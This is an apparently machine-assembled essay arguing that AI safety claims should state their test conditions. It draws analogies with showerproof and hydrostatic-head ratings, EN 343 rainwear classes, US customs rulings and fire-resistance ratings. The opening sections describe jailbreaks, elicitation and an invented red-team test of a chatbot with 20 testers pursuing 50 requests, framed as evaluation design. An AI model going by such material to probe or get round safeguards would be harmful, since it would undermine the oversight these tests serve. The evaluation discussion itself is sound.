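# Should AI safety labels state their test conditions? Lessons from "showerproof", hydrostatic head and building-product ratings

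## What a safety claim says, and what it leaves out

A safety claim is a statement that a product will protect people from some harm or will not cause one. Sellers make such claims about coats, doors and building materials, and AI companies make them about chatbots. Some claims include details of a test, such as the water pressure a fabric withstood or the minutes a door held back a fire, while others are just one reassuring word.

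Textile Glossary's *Showerproof* defines the term as treating a fabric to "delay the absorption and penetration of water", but doesn't specify how much water or how long a delay. ACAI Outdoorwear, a clothing seller, tells customers in *Waterproof vs Shower Resistant Outdoorwear* that showerproof material will keep them dry "in a light shower" but not in a downpour. Neither source gives a figure for the heaviest rain that counts as a light shower.

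The word "safe" leaves out the same information when it describes a chatbot. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes each version of Claude, the AI behind Anthropic's chatbot, as the company's "best attempt to deploy a model that is both safe and beneficial". That sentence doesn't specify a harm or a test, although the document is a statement of aims rather than a product label, and Anthropic publishes test results elsewhere.

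If a "showerproof" coat leaks after twenty minutes, the buyer cannot tell whether the coat failed or the rain was more than a shower. Similarly, if someone needs two hundred tries to get a "safe" chatbot to explain how to break into a computer network, the word "safe" does not make clear whether the claim covered someone that persistent.

### Unrated terms, grades and ratings

"Showerproof" and "safe" are unrated terms, which offer assurance without naming a test or a level. "Waterproof" is another, and it is literally false of any fabric. The testing company SGS explains in *The Background to Rain Resistance in Clothing and Other Textiles* (2019) that "proof" would mean no water gets through at any pressure, but a tester can always raise the pressure until the fabric bursts. In practice, sellers call a fabric waterproof once it reaches some level of resistance. According to *Water Resistant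 Versus Waterproof Jackets*, by the outdoor retailer REI, the industry has no agreed figure for that level, so buyers have to trust the brand and cannot easily compare brands.

A grade is a place on an ordered scale, such as "good" or "class 3". In the spray test, a tester sprays water on the face of a fabric and grades it from 0 to 5. According to the company Germes, 5 means the face did not get wet. A shopper can see that 4 is better than 3, but only someone who knows the test can tell how wet a grade-3 coat gets, or that the grade describes the coat's surface and not whether the wearer stays dry.

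A rating is a result plus the test conditions that produced it. Electrical engineers have long used the word this way. Electropedia defines a *rated value* (2001) as a value "established for a specified set of operating conditions". Everyday usage is looser, and the textile trade calls the 0-to-5 spray result a "spray rating", though it is only a grade if the test conditions are not given with it.

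An older rainwear specification from the American standards body ASTM sorts fabrics into three categories, "shower", "rain" and "storm". The "shower" test applies the pressure of a column of water 600 mm high for 30 seconds and allows a weight gain of at most one gram. The "rain" test differs only in lasting two minutes, which few shoppers would guess from the names. The "storm" test applies 915 mm for five minutes. The tag on a coat in the "shower" category could therefore give an unrated term ("showerproof"), a grade ("category: shower, lowest of three") or a rating ("at most 1 gram of weight gain at 600 mm for 30 seconds").

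Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that AI models have no comparable standard, so checking whether one is safe is meaningless, and that a model released without a clear statement of its safe uses is unsafe. One reader objected that the rod is exactly as safe with or without a standard, and that the standard only changes how wise it is to put the rod in a car. The reader is right about the rod. A rating changes what the buyer can know. An unrated chatbot could be as safe as a rated one, but nobody outside the company would be able to tell.

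### The AI terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that are useful for writing a chatbot's rating. A model is a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, and a deployed system is one in operational use. The chatbot a customer uses is a deployed system with a model at its core.

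A safeguard is a measure against harmful help or misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or they can put the safeguard elsewhere in the system. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* recounts that before the 2024 US election, the company looked into when Claude might give outdated voting information, then added a banner to its app that directed users to authoritative sources. A test of the model alone would have missed the banner.

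A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. It matters because casual testing may miss some of a model's abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as an open research problem how to efficiently infer rare or suppressed capabilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities and risks.

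Researchers disagree about whether a model can be called safe apart from the system it is used in. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with few exceptions, safety questions are meaningless without a context. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, while the malicious content is on a linked web page that the model never saw. A model could refuse to write all such notes only by refusing to write emails. They make an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

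A reader of a safety claim doesn't have to settle that dispute, but does need to know which of the two the testers examined. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety tests examine isolated prompts and responses at the level of the model, without the interface or the people who will use it. This is like testing a swatch of fabric instead of the finished coat, which has seams that can leak.

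### The eight parts of a complete claim

The Institute for Standardization of Serbia publishes a definition of *claim*, taken from an international standard, with a note that a claim should be clearly identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation against specified requirements. A claim based on a test needs eight pieces of information to meet both conditions. The table lists them for a raincoat and a chatbot. Both products and all their results are invented.

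| Part | Raincoat | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Property: what the claim is about | Keeping water from passing through | Not giving usable instructions for breaking into a company's network |
| Item tested | Outer fabric, five specimens from different places in the cloth | A numbered version of the model, inside the company's public app, on a given date |
| Preparation | Five machine washes | Normal safeguards on, web search off, no extra training |
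| Load: what the test applies | Steadily rising water pressure | Twenty testers with some programming experience and no inside knowledge, 40 hours each |
| Procedure | Clamp the specimen, pump water against it at a fixed rate, watch the other side | Testers pursue 50 set requests, rewording them as often as they like; two security specialists read the answers |
| Endpoint: what counts as failure | Water comes through in a third place | Both specialists judge an answer complete enough to act on |
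| Result | 1,500 mm of water, the lowest of the five specimens | Testers reached the endpoint on 4 of the 50 requests |
| Uses to which the result applies | Rain on the fabric; not seams, zips or years of wear | Members of the public in the app; not expert attackers, later versions or other products with the same model |

The raincoat's test result is its hydrostatic head, the height of the water column whose pressure the fabric withstood. The chatbot's load is a group of people trying to get something from it, so a full description of that load is a threat condition, meaning a specified attacker with a given level of skill, access, tools, time and number of attempts.

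Leaving out any one part, such as how the sample was prepared, can change what the result means. For smooth fabrics, the ASTM specification requires a water-repellency score of 90 when the cloth is new, but only 70 after five launderings or three dry cleanings. A tag that gave the score as "90" without mentioning washing would describe the coat only as it was when new.

The property is harder to define for AI than for cloth. Participants at a US workshop used "safety" for different things, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). In AI that generates text it could mean no invented facts, and in autonomous aircraft it could mean avoiding collisions. Even a specific harm needs further definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a danger threshold for models that could help an amateur make a bioweapon, where the weapon must "meaningfully"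 add to the severe harm that person could do. Someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Testers can't ethically watch an amateur build the weapon, so they may substitute a test such as a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. A column of water is also a stand-in for rain, but a much closer one. If a label makes a claim about the weapon based on the exam, the reader needs to know about the exam.

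Textile test standards routinely state what the tests can be used for. BSI's *Textile fabrics determination of resistance to surface wetting spray test*, which contains the international spray-test standard, warns against using the result to predict whether rain will get through a fabric, because the test does not measure penetration. The scope of BSI's *Textiles determination of resistance to water penetration impact penetration test* allows predictions about rain and clothing but excludes fabrics that do not lie flat under tension.

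### Capability claims and safety claims

A capability claim has the form "this model can do X", while a safety claim has the form "this system will not do X" or, more strongly, "nobody can make it do X". *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* makes a similar distinction between positive claims about software, such as that a program is dependable, and negative ones, such as that its code lacks certain weaknesses.

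Showing that a model can do something takes different evidence from showing that it cannot. One success shows that the model can do it, at least once and under the conditions of that test. One jailbreak refutes the claim that nobody can make the chatbot explain a break-in, but a thousand failed jailbreaks do not prove the claim, because the next attempt might work. Dijkstra made this point about software in general in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969. A program has too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness, so testing can reveal bugs but never their absence.

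Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, considers the set of things that will never suffer a bad outcome, such as passwords that no one will ever guess. A successful guess shows that a password is outside this set, but no observation can show that a password is inside it, because someone may still guess it later. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that did not prove it was secure.

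Stating conditions solves part of this problem. Suppose a developer lists definite goals, and let Y<sub>g</sub> be the set of things that meet them. Testers can observe whether something belongs to Y<sub>g</sub>. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies Dijkstra's claim in a similar way, noting that a tester who tries every input in a finite range has shown that the program works for that range. But Herley's Y<sub>g</sub> is not the same set as Y, because an attacker who uses a method outside the list can defeat a system that met every goal on it. A product rated as meeting the goals is therefore in Y<sub>g</sub> but not necessarily in Y, where its owner would like it to be.

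Even a limited range of conditions is usually too large to test completely for a chatbot. In the invented example, twenty people spent 40 hours each and failed on 46 of the 50 requests. It is reasonable to infer that another twenty people of the same description would do about as badly, but the test did not establish that. Finding no fault is still evidence, but its strength depends on how hard the testers looked, so the claim should state the load. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that unknown prompting techniques may bring out more dangerous behaviour than testers saw, and recommends treating measured capabilities as lower bounds and adding a safety margin.

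A negative result can be strong evidence of safety when the test is easier than the real task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon, so a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to help make the weapon. The inference holds only if the testers were good enough at eliciting what the model knew.

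### Two questions

Should claims about the safety and capability of AI systems come with their test conditions, as the better claims about coats and doors do? This question is partly about whether developers should disclose the conditions and partly about whether AI tests are good enough for the disclosure to mean anything.

The two questions can have different answers. A developer could print all eight parts of a very poor test. Printing them would at least let a specialist see that the test was poor, but it might also make an unreliable number look like an engineering figure. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its test records, which separate whether a response met the criterion from whether the evidence is enough to support the claim. In one of its examples, a chatbot replies to a question about taking public transit during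 a measles outbreak. Assessors can settle whether that reply meets a criterion about airborne transmission and still doubt that one reply supports any conclusion about the chatbot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise lists substantiating a claim and limiting reliance to what the evidence warrants as separate duties.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes AI testing as an immature science, or even an "art", in which changing the wording of prompts can significantly alter the results. A 1,500 mm column of water exerts practically the same pressure in every laboratory, but a test by twenty people "with some programming experience" could be much more demanding at one company than at another.

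## Showerproof, waterproof and hydrostatic head

The current edition of ISO 811, *Textiles — Determination of resistance to water penetration* (International Organization for Standardization, 2018), sets out the hydrostatic pressure test, which measures a fabric's hydrostatic head. Few product tests use a load as easy to reproduce as water, yet the standard lists twelve items for the laboratory's report. Several of them, such as water temperature and test speed, can change the result.

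### How a laboratory finds the hydrostatic head

The tester takes at least five specimens from different parts of the cloth, so that no two contain the same yarns, and avoids ironing them or folding them sharply. A clamp holds each specimen flat and exposes 100 square centimetres of its outer face to distilled water, which may press from above or below.

The pressure then rises steadily, by either 10 or 60 centimetres of water per minute. A fabric that leaks at 1.5 metres takes fifteen minutes to fail at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one. ISO cautions that the two rates may give different results, and considers the faster one more suitable for very resistant fabrics. The laboratory also chooses between water at 20°C and 27°C. Warmer water lowers the hydrostatic head by an amount that varies between fabrics. Solvent vapour in the room, such as ether, can also affect the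 result.

The test ends when water appears in a third place. The tester counts several drops through one spot as a single leak, ignores very fine droplets that do not grow, and discards the test if water comes through at the edge of the clamp. The laboratory and its customer can agree to end the test at the first drop instead, as long as this is recorded in the report.

Finally, the laboratory reports each specimen's result and the mean. The individual results matter because a mean of 1,500 mm could come from four specimens that held to 1,800 mm and one that leaked at 300 mm. ISO warns that five specimens are too few for some purposes. Anyone using the test to support broad claims about protective clothing should plan a larger sample with proper statistics.

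These details have changed. ISO's *Method of test for resistance of fabrics to penetration by water* (1968) already had the three-place endpoint, but it allowed only the slower rate and called for four specimens. It was mainly for water-repellent fabrics that let air through.

### Pascals and metres of water

Some standards give the pressure in pascals instead of as a height of water, and window makers use pascals for their classes too. The conversion is

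p = ρgh

where p is the pressure in pascals, ρ is the density of water (about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is the height of the column in metres. The width of the column makes no difference. Dividing the pressure by ρg, or 9,810, gives the height:

- 8,000 Pa is 0.82 metres of water.
- 13,000 Pa is 1.33 metres.
- 20,000 Pa is 2.04 metres.

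A pressure of 8,000 Pa pushes on the 100 square centimetres of fabric in the clamp with the weight of about 8 kilograms, and 20,000 Pa with the weight of about 20 kilograms.

### Four classes, three pressures

Those three pressures are the thresholds in EN 343, the European standard for protective rainwear. Its last edition, *Protective clothing* (European Committee for Standardization, 2019), covers protection against rain, snowflakes, fog and ground humidity, but not splashes or waves.

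EN ISO 24232, published as CEN's *Protective clothing* (2025), replaced EN 343 in October 2025, with an April 2026 deadline for national standards bodies to adopt it. BSI's *Protective clothing. Protection against rain* (2019), the British edition of EN 343, stopped being current on 27 October 2025. The change makes little difference to buyers. According to *EN 343 / EN ISO 24232 rain*, a page from the workwear maker Fristads, the new standard has the same content, pictogram and classes, and existing EN 343 certificates stay valid until they expire.

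The standard has four classes of resistance to water penetration, with class 4 the highest. SATRA's *The EN 343 protective clothing standard*, from a testing company, gives these requirements for the fabric and the seams:

| Class | Pressure for fabric and seams | Condition of the fabric | Condition of the seams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 Pa (0.82 m) | New | New |
| 2 | 8,000 Pa (0.82 m) | After each pretreatment | New |
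| 3 | 13,000 Pa (1.33 m) | After each pretreatment | New |
| 4 | 20,000 Pa (2.04 m) | After each pretreatment | After cleaning |

The pretreatments imitate use. The laboratory cleans the fabric, rubs it, flexes it repeatedly and exposes it to fuel and oil.

Classes 1 and 2 require the same pressure, but class 2 adds a requirement about wear. A buyer who knows only that class 2 is better might wrongly guess that it copes with heavier rain. Suppose one fabric withstands 25,000 Pa when new but only 7,000 Pa after rubbing, while another withstands 8,500 Pa throughout. The first belongs in class 1 and the second in class 2, although the first is far more resistant when new. A worker who needs a coat for one wet afternoon could reasonably prefer the first fabric, and an employer who wants a coat to last two winters could prefer the second, but the class number alone would not help them choose.

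The seams have easier requirements than the fabric. In classes 2 and 3, seams only have to pass when new, so neither class indicates how well they resist water after a wash.

Sellers sometimes drop these conditions when they explain the classes to customers. *EN 343 Protective clothing against the rain*, from the workwear company Planam, correctly converts the pressures into millimetres of water. But its table reduces the four pretreatments to "washing", and its text describes the figures as the pressure at which the first drops come through. Under ISO 811, the result is normally the pressure at which water has come through in three places.

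The rainwear standard also handles weak specimens differently from the basic test. CEN's 2023 draft of EN ISO 24232 requires every specimen to reach the specified pressure, and if a fabric performs differently along its length and across it, the weaker direction counts. If one specimen fails, the laboratory tests another set, and all of those must pass. The imaginary fabric with a mean of 1,500 mm and one specimen at 300 mm would therefore not get even class 1 from that set, although its mean is above the class 3 threshold.

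A coat can still leak when its fabric and seams are sound. SATRA mentions water creeping up the arms from the cuffs and pockets filling up. ISO's *Protective clothing — Protection against rain* (2024) describes an optional test for this, in which large, high-energy drops fall from above on a manikin wearing the finished garment. The test does not cover hail or strong winds. A coat that has undergone it can carry an "R" on its label; without the R, the label covers only the materials and seams. VDP's *From EN 343 to EN ISO 24232:2025*, a supplier's guide, gives the example "Wp 3, Ret 2, R", meaning class 3 for water penetration, class 2 for breathability, and a test of the whole garment.

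### Spray tests and shower tests

SGS explains that the spray test, which grades only the surface of a fabric, can give a different result from the hydrostatic test. A jacket made of absorbent fabric with a waterproof coating on the back gets a poor grade in the spray test because the outside soaks up water, but it does well in the hydrostatic test because the coating holds the water back. Makers often add a water-repellent finish to the outside of such jackets so that most of the rain runs off.

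Shower tests fall between the two. They drop or spray water on the fabric, as the spray test does, but measure how much gets through. SGS names the Wira shower test and the Bundesmann test, which European laboratories once used. In AATCC 35, a test from the American Association of Textile Chemists and Colorists, the tester mounts the fabric upright with blotting paper behind it, sprays the fabric from a small nozzle, and weighs the paper to find how much water it absorbed.

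Testers also used the hydrostatic test for less resistant materials, raising the pressure more slowly. Heads of 30 to 80 centimetres were common for waxed cotton jackets, tents and motorcycle coats, according to SGS. The top of that range is just below the 82 centimetres that class 1 now requires. SGS reports that the trade no longer considers the hydrostatic test appropriate for such low values and tends to use the spray test instead, which does not measure penetration.

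### Words that outlived their tests

Clothing retailers once gave some of the vague words measured meanings, so measured ratings did not simply replace those words. Using the Wira or Bundesmann test, retailers called a fabric "rain resistant" if less than 25 millilitres of water came through in ten minutes, and "shower resistant" if the amount was between 25 and 50 millilitres, or up to about three tablespoons.

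Those tests have since become rare. SGS reports that the Wira and Bundesmann machines are hard to find and that a third device, the Credit Rain Simulator, seems to have disappeared. Shops still sell "showerproof" and "shower resistant" clothing, often without a figure for how much water it lets through.

Recent editions of *Textile Terms and Definitions*, a trade reference work, reserve "waterproof" for a fabric whose hydrostatic head equals its bursting pressure, so that the cloth bursts before it leaks. They call other fabrics that keep water out "water penetration resistant". The definition is precise but not much use for choosing a coat, because it excludes a strong fabric that leaks at 20 metres of water but includes a flimsy one that bursts at a low pressure without leaking.

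The restriction is not widely followed in shops, or even in the standards. The introduction to CEN's 2019 standard calls "water proofness" the most important property of rainwear, and the standard defines a liner as an insert "with a waterproof property". Sellers also turn the classes back into words. VDP calls class 1 "basic protection", class 2 "average protection" and class 3 "high protection". These descriptions don't show that "basic" and "average" fabrics are tested at the same water pressure.

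### "Water resistant" in US customs law

The United States has a legal definition of "water resistant" for clothing, because the term affects import duty. *Customs Ruling of the Week* (2022), from the law-firm blog CM Trade Law, describes a children's jacket from Vietnam. The duty was 7.1 percent of the jacket's value if it was water resistant and 27.7 percent if it was not.

The definition is in Additional U.S. Note 2 to Chapter 62 of the tariff. The garment must let through no more than 1.0 gram of water after two minutes "under a head pressure of 600 millimeters" when tested by the current version of AATCC 35.

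The 600 mm in the American test is the height of the water column that feeds the spray nozzle, so it sets how hard the water hits the fabric. In ISO 811 the water presses directly on the fabric, and the hydrostatic head is the height of the water when the fabric fails. Passing the American test at 600 mm therefore does not show that a jacket could hold back a 600 mm column, and the figure cannot be compared with the 816 mm for class 1.

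In an old edition of the US International Trade Commission's tariff, *Articles of Apparel and Clothing Accessories, Not Knitted or Crocheted*, the note specified the 1985 version of the test, and it still did in the 2016 tariff. By October 2022 the note referred to the "current version". Naming a fixed edition keeps the meaning of the term stable but ties the law to an ageing method. Under the newer wording, a revision by the textile chemists' association can change which coats qualify for the lower duty.

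The note also requires the water resistance to come from rubber or plastics applied to the shell or lining, so a tightly woven fabric that passed the test without a coating would not count. In January 2025 Representative Chellie Pingree introduced a U.S. House bill, the *Protect Our Clothes from PFAS Act* (2025), which would delete this requirement and keep the water test. PFAS are long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that manufacturers have used in water-repellent finishes. U.S. Customs and Border Protection was still applying the requirement in May 2025, in its ruling *The tariff classification of a pair of women’s trousers from Portugal* (2025). The agency warned that the plastics in newer, more environmentally friendly finishes may be hard to detect, and advised the importer to keep a sample of the finish.

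The importer of the trousers had sent in a laboratory report, but for a different test from the one in the tariff. Importers had made this mistake before. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of women’s jackets and pants from Macau* (2008), the garments combined two fabrics, and the laboratory had tested one with AATCC 35 and the other with AATCC 22. AATCC 22 is a spray test for water repellency (AATCC, *Changes in 2026 Manual*, 2026), so it could not show how much water came through. Customs decided that it could not tell from the reports whether the garments qualified. In 2023 another importer sent Customs a report, also based on AATCC 22, that a jacket's fabric "qualifies as water resistant".

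A dispute over boys' quilted jackets shows how a garment can leak and still meet the definition. The jackets were imported as water resistant in August 2016. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 2704-18-100981* (2020), the agency's laboratory failed a jacket because water seeped through the quilting stitches. The test calls for an eight-inch square of fabric, but the rows of stitching were only three inches apart, so the laboratory could not cut a piece without stitches.

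Under earlier rulings, an importer in this position could submit a separate piece of identical fabric. The importer sent a navy swatch, which passed. Customs first rejected the swatch and charged the higher duty because the jacket in the laboratory was black. After the importer protested, the laboratory compared the two fabrics. Both were woven polyester with nearly the same number of yarns per inch, although one had a polyacrylate coating and the other polyurethane. In September 2020, Customs decided that the fabrics were identical for this purpose and gave the jackets the 7.1 percent rate.

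The decision makes sense as a way to classify fabric, but a child wears the whole coat, including the stitches that leaked in the laboratory. If the importer had not sent a swatch, Customs would have tested the stitched fabric, and the same jackets would not have counted as water resistant.

Another part of the tariff does require evidence about seams. To count as "recreational performance outerwear", a garment must have sealed seams that themselves pass AATCC 35. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of men’s and women’s jackets from China* (2025), an importer of parkas had a passing report for the fabric but no evidence that the seams were water resistant. Customs found the parkas eligible for the category, but noted that it had not tested the seams and might do so when the goods arrived.

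### Where the hydrostatic test goes wrong

At high pressures in the hydrostatic test, the water can push the fabric into a dome, which stretches the microscopic pores in its coating and lets water through. SGS notes that this would not happen in a garment however hard it rained. A fine mesh clamped over the fabric can stop it from ballooning, but the mesh also makes any drops that come through harder to see.

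If the specimen's pores are very small, water may come through in droplets too fine to see, so that the surface just looks wet. Two careful testers could then record different pressures for the same specimen. ISO's instruction to ignore fine droplets that do not grow helps when there are only a few, but it does not define when a surface that is slowly getting damp has failed.

Both problems are worst for the most resistant fabrics, which also have the most impressive numbers to advertise. SGS has seen claims of up to 20 metres and observes that marketers prefer to write this as 20,000 mm. For manual pressure gauges, ISO recommends one that reads up to 1 metre of water for fabrics like gabardine and up to 2 metres for more tightly woven ones, which suggests the range the test was designed for. Reaching 20 metres takes more than half an hour at the faster of the two permitted rates, and by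 the end the water presses on the small piece of clamped cloth with the weight of about 200 kilograms.

A claim of 20,000 mm may accurately report the water pressure a fabric withstood in the test clamp, but it is weak evidence that a coat will keep its wearer dry, because it doesn't account for the seams, the cuffs or the effects of washing. Advertising regulators have had to rule on claims about outdoor wear. Readers may also confuse the figure with class 4, which requires 20,000 Pa. That is only 2,040 mm of water, about a tenth of the pressure on the advertised fabric, but a class 4 fabric has to withstand it after cleaning, rubbing, flexing and contact with fuel and oil.

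## From fireproof to hours, and from weathertight to pascals

After a devastating warehouse fire in the Cripplegate district of London in 1897, the architect Edwin Sachs set up the British Fire Prevention Committee to test materials sold as "fireproof". *The Rise and Rise of Fire Resistance* (Law and Bisby, 2020) describes the committee's testing station in a garden beside the Great Western Railway. Workers built floors, walls and doors, and the members heated them with gas burners and recorded the results. In July 1903 the committee held an International Fire Prevention Congress in London and asked the delegates to stop using the word "fireproof".

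### The 1903 resolutions

Sachs told the congress that "fraudulently-disposed traders" used the word "fireproof" to sell bad materials to unwary builders, architects and landlords. The delegates resolved that avoiding the word was "essential" and recommended "fire-resisting" instead, according to the text the British Fire Prevention Committee (1904) published the following year. They reasoned that materials differ in how long they resist a fire and at what temperatures.

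"Fire-resisting" promises less than "fireproof", but it is still an unrated term. The congress therefore also adopted three grades, called temporary, partial and full protection, with minimum test conditions for each. The committee wanted people to match the grade to the building, since a city warehouse full of heavy, highly inflammable goods needs very different protection from a suburban tenement. These were the conditions for floors and ceilings:

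| Protection | Class | Time | Temperature | Weight per square foot | Area tested | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A | 45 min | 1,500°F (816°C) | Optional | 100 sq ft | 2 min |
| Temporary | B | 60 min | 1,500°F (816°C) | Optional | 200 sq ft | 2 min |
| Partial | A | 90 min | 1,800°F (982°C) | 112 lb | 100 sq ft | 2 min |
| Partial | B | 120 min | 1,800°F (982°C) | 168 lb | 200 sq ft | 2 min |
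| Full | A | 150 min | 1,800°F (982°C) | 224 lb | 100 sq ft | 2 min |
| Full | B | 240 min | 1,800°F (982°C) | 280 lb | 200 sq ft | 5 min |

Each column rules out a different easy test. If the table gave only a time, a maker could run a small, cool fire for four hours. A floor that survives a fire while empty may collapse under stored goods, so the table also gives a weight. For the highest class, this is 280 pounds per square foot, or about 1,370 kilograms per square metre. A small sample might leave out the joints and long spans where a floor is weakest. Testers also applied water under pressure, like the jet from a firefighter's hose, which can break hot material that has survived the flames.

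The table does not define what counts as failure. Law and Bisby found no sign that the congress considered what a floor had to do to pass, so two laboratories could have run identical fires and disagreed about when the floor failed. The first British standard for the test, in 1932, defined three kinds of failure: the far side gets too hot, cracks form that let flames through, or the structure loses its rigidity or collapses.

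The committee wrote that "the time standard alone should suffice" for popular use, while people with a technical interest could look up the temperatures, weights and water in the table. For the public, it summarised temporary protection as resistance to fire for at least three-quarters of an hour, partial protection as resistance to "a fierce fire" for an hour and a half, and full protection as the same for two and a half hours.

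The summary reduces the extra 300°F to the word "fierce". It omits the weight and the water, so a reader could not tell that a floor with temporary protection might have passed with no load on it. The summary was still useful to a specialist, because each time corresponded to a row of the table. An architect who knew that a floor had passed the committee's 90-minute test could look up the other test conditions.

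A short label for a chatbot would need the same kind of table to explain it. If every developer chose its own testers and definition of failure, a specialist could not work out the test conditions from a figure such as "withstood 40 hours of attempts".

### From "fireproof" to hours in the United States

The American delegate Ira Woolson took the London standards home to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), where he chaired a committee on fire-resistive construction. *Fire Protection History-Part 95* (Schulte, 2012) includes part of the committee's 1914 report. Many people believed that the contents of a "fireproof" building could not burn. When flames came out of the windows, some newspapers printed "fireproof but it burns".

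The public took the builders' claim about the structure as a claim about the people and furniture inside. According to the committee, lawmakers made a similar mistake. They kept demanding more fire-resistant construction and paid little or no attention to the contents, although fires in furniture and goods had killed many people, sometimes in buildings that suffered little damage.

In 1917 Woolson's committee found the terms "full", "partial" and "temporary" unsatisfactory and replaced them with "four-hour", "two-hour" and "one-hour" protection. A year later another NFPA committee advised people to stop using "fireproof". In a report reproduced in *Fire Protection History-Part 257* (Schulte, 2014), the committee warned that indiscriminate use of the word had often produced "a feeling of security entirely unwarranted". It defined "fire-resistive" materials as those that satisfactorily resist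 fire under the specifications of the Joint Conference on Fire Tests. This went further than the London resolution, because a seller who called a material "fire-resistive" was now claiming that it met a particular specification.

### Minutes in a furnace

The American furnace test also dates from 1917. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Fire Tests of Building Construction and Materials* (2022) has essentially the same heating curve as the original. To test a wall, a laboratory builds a sample and heats one side in a furnace, which must reach 1,000°F after five minutes, 1,700°F after an hour and 2,000°F after four hours. According to the US standards agency NIST, the wall fails when its far side becomes 250°F hotter on average or 325°F hotter at any one point, when hot gases come through and set fire to a piece of cotton, or when it can no longer hold the weight it was designed for. The rating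 is the time to the first of these failures, rounded down to the half-hour for times up to two hours, so walls that fail after 61 minutes and 89 minutes both get a one-hour rating. Where the rules require it, the tester also turns a fire hose on the sample after heating.

A one-hour wall may last more or less than an hour in a real fire, because the fire will not follow the furnace curve. Its heat depends on the amount and arrangement of fuel, the air supply, the size and shape of the room, and how much heat the walls absorb. The fire engineers' society SFPE notes that real fires can be more or less severe than the furnace in duration, rate of heating and peak temperature. The test also leaves out the joints between a wall and the floor, and normally any holes for electrical sockets. The Alaska Department of Public Safety says a four-hour wall may or may not resist a real fire for 240 minutes.

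The furnace curve has no cooling phase, although some structures fail while they cool. Law and Bisby give the example of a car park in Gretzenbach, Switzerland, where such a failure killed people. They also list eminent fire scientists who wanted to change the test or get rid of it, including Kunio Kawagoe, who said his ambition was to abolish it.

Law and Bisby nevertheless defend the test as a useful proxy. An element that lasts longer in the furnace will very likely do better in a real fire, other things being equal, as long as it does not add fuel. Fires have rarely caused major structural failures, which suggests the test has been good enough for ordinary buildings, although severe fires are rare too. The defence is weaker for unusual buildings, and the rules do not define which buildings are unusual.

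ASTM describes its results as a "relative measure" of comparable elements. On that reading, a buyer can use the hours to choose between two walls, but not to decide how long to stay in a burning building. The trade magazine Walls & Ceilings reports that people commonly make this mistake. The mistake is easy to make because an hour in a furnace sounds like an hour in a fire. Few people would try to convert 1,500 mm of hydrostatic head into minutes of rain.

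In 1917 Woolson urged his colleagues to get the curve as nearly right as possible before adopting it, warning that afterwards "it will be pretty hard to change it". A century of results now depends on the curve, and a better one would make new ratings hard to compare with old ones.

### How many minutes a building needs

The London congress graded floors but did not decide which buildings needed which grade. That required a way to relate furnace time to real fires. In the 1920s Simon Ingberg of the US National Bureau of Standards burned ordinary building contents in real rooms and recorded the temperatures. He proposed that two fires were equally severe if the areas under their graphs of temperature against time were equal. By this rule, twenty minutes at 1,000°C would count roughly the same as forty minutes at 500°C, although a steel beam might survive the second fire and not the first.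 Ingberg knew the rule was an approximation, and it has no theoretical justification, but it let him estimate the furnace time a building needed from the weight of combustible contents per square foot of floor.

A British government committee used this work in 1946. It judged that flats and offices contained little fuel, so a structure with a one-hour rating should normally survive even if everything inside burned. It also introduced a half-hour rating for structures it did not expect to survive such a fire. This rating was meant to give people time to leave and firefighters a chance to act. The labels "30 minutes" and "60 minutes" therefore served different purposes, although they look like two amounts of the same protection.

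Later rules were based on compromise as much as physics. England's recommendation of 120 minutes for buildings over 30 metres tall came from an attempt to reconcile national guidance with London's local rules. The same guidance has an 18-metre threshold, converted from a 60-foot limit that Law and Bisby trace to the firefighting methods and equipment of the 1850s.

In 2001 Scotland stopped stating its requirements in minutes and went back to three words, "short", "medium" and "long". Paul Stollard, the civil servant behind the change, said "we must get away from numbers" because they confused people about how long a structure would last in a real fire. Sachs's committee had thought the public could use the time and leave the rest to specialists, but Stollard thought the time was the part most likely to mislead.

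The Scottish case counts against the view that a number always informs better than a word. Unlike "fireproof", Scotland's new words were grades, and the guidance linked each one to a range of building heights: short for buildings under 7.5 metres, medium up to 18 metres and long up to 60 metres. The guidance did not cover buildings above 60 metres.

### Testing a window in wind and rain

Window makers have a similar problem with "weathertight", because a window that keeps out rain on a calm day may leak in a gale. The European standard EN 12208, *Windows and doors* (CEN, 1999), sorts both into watertightness classes. A window can have separate classes for wind load, air leakage and burglar resistance.

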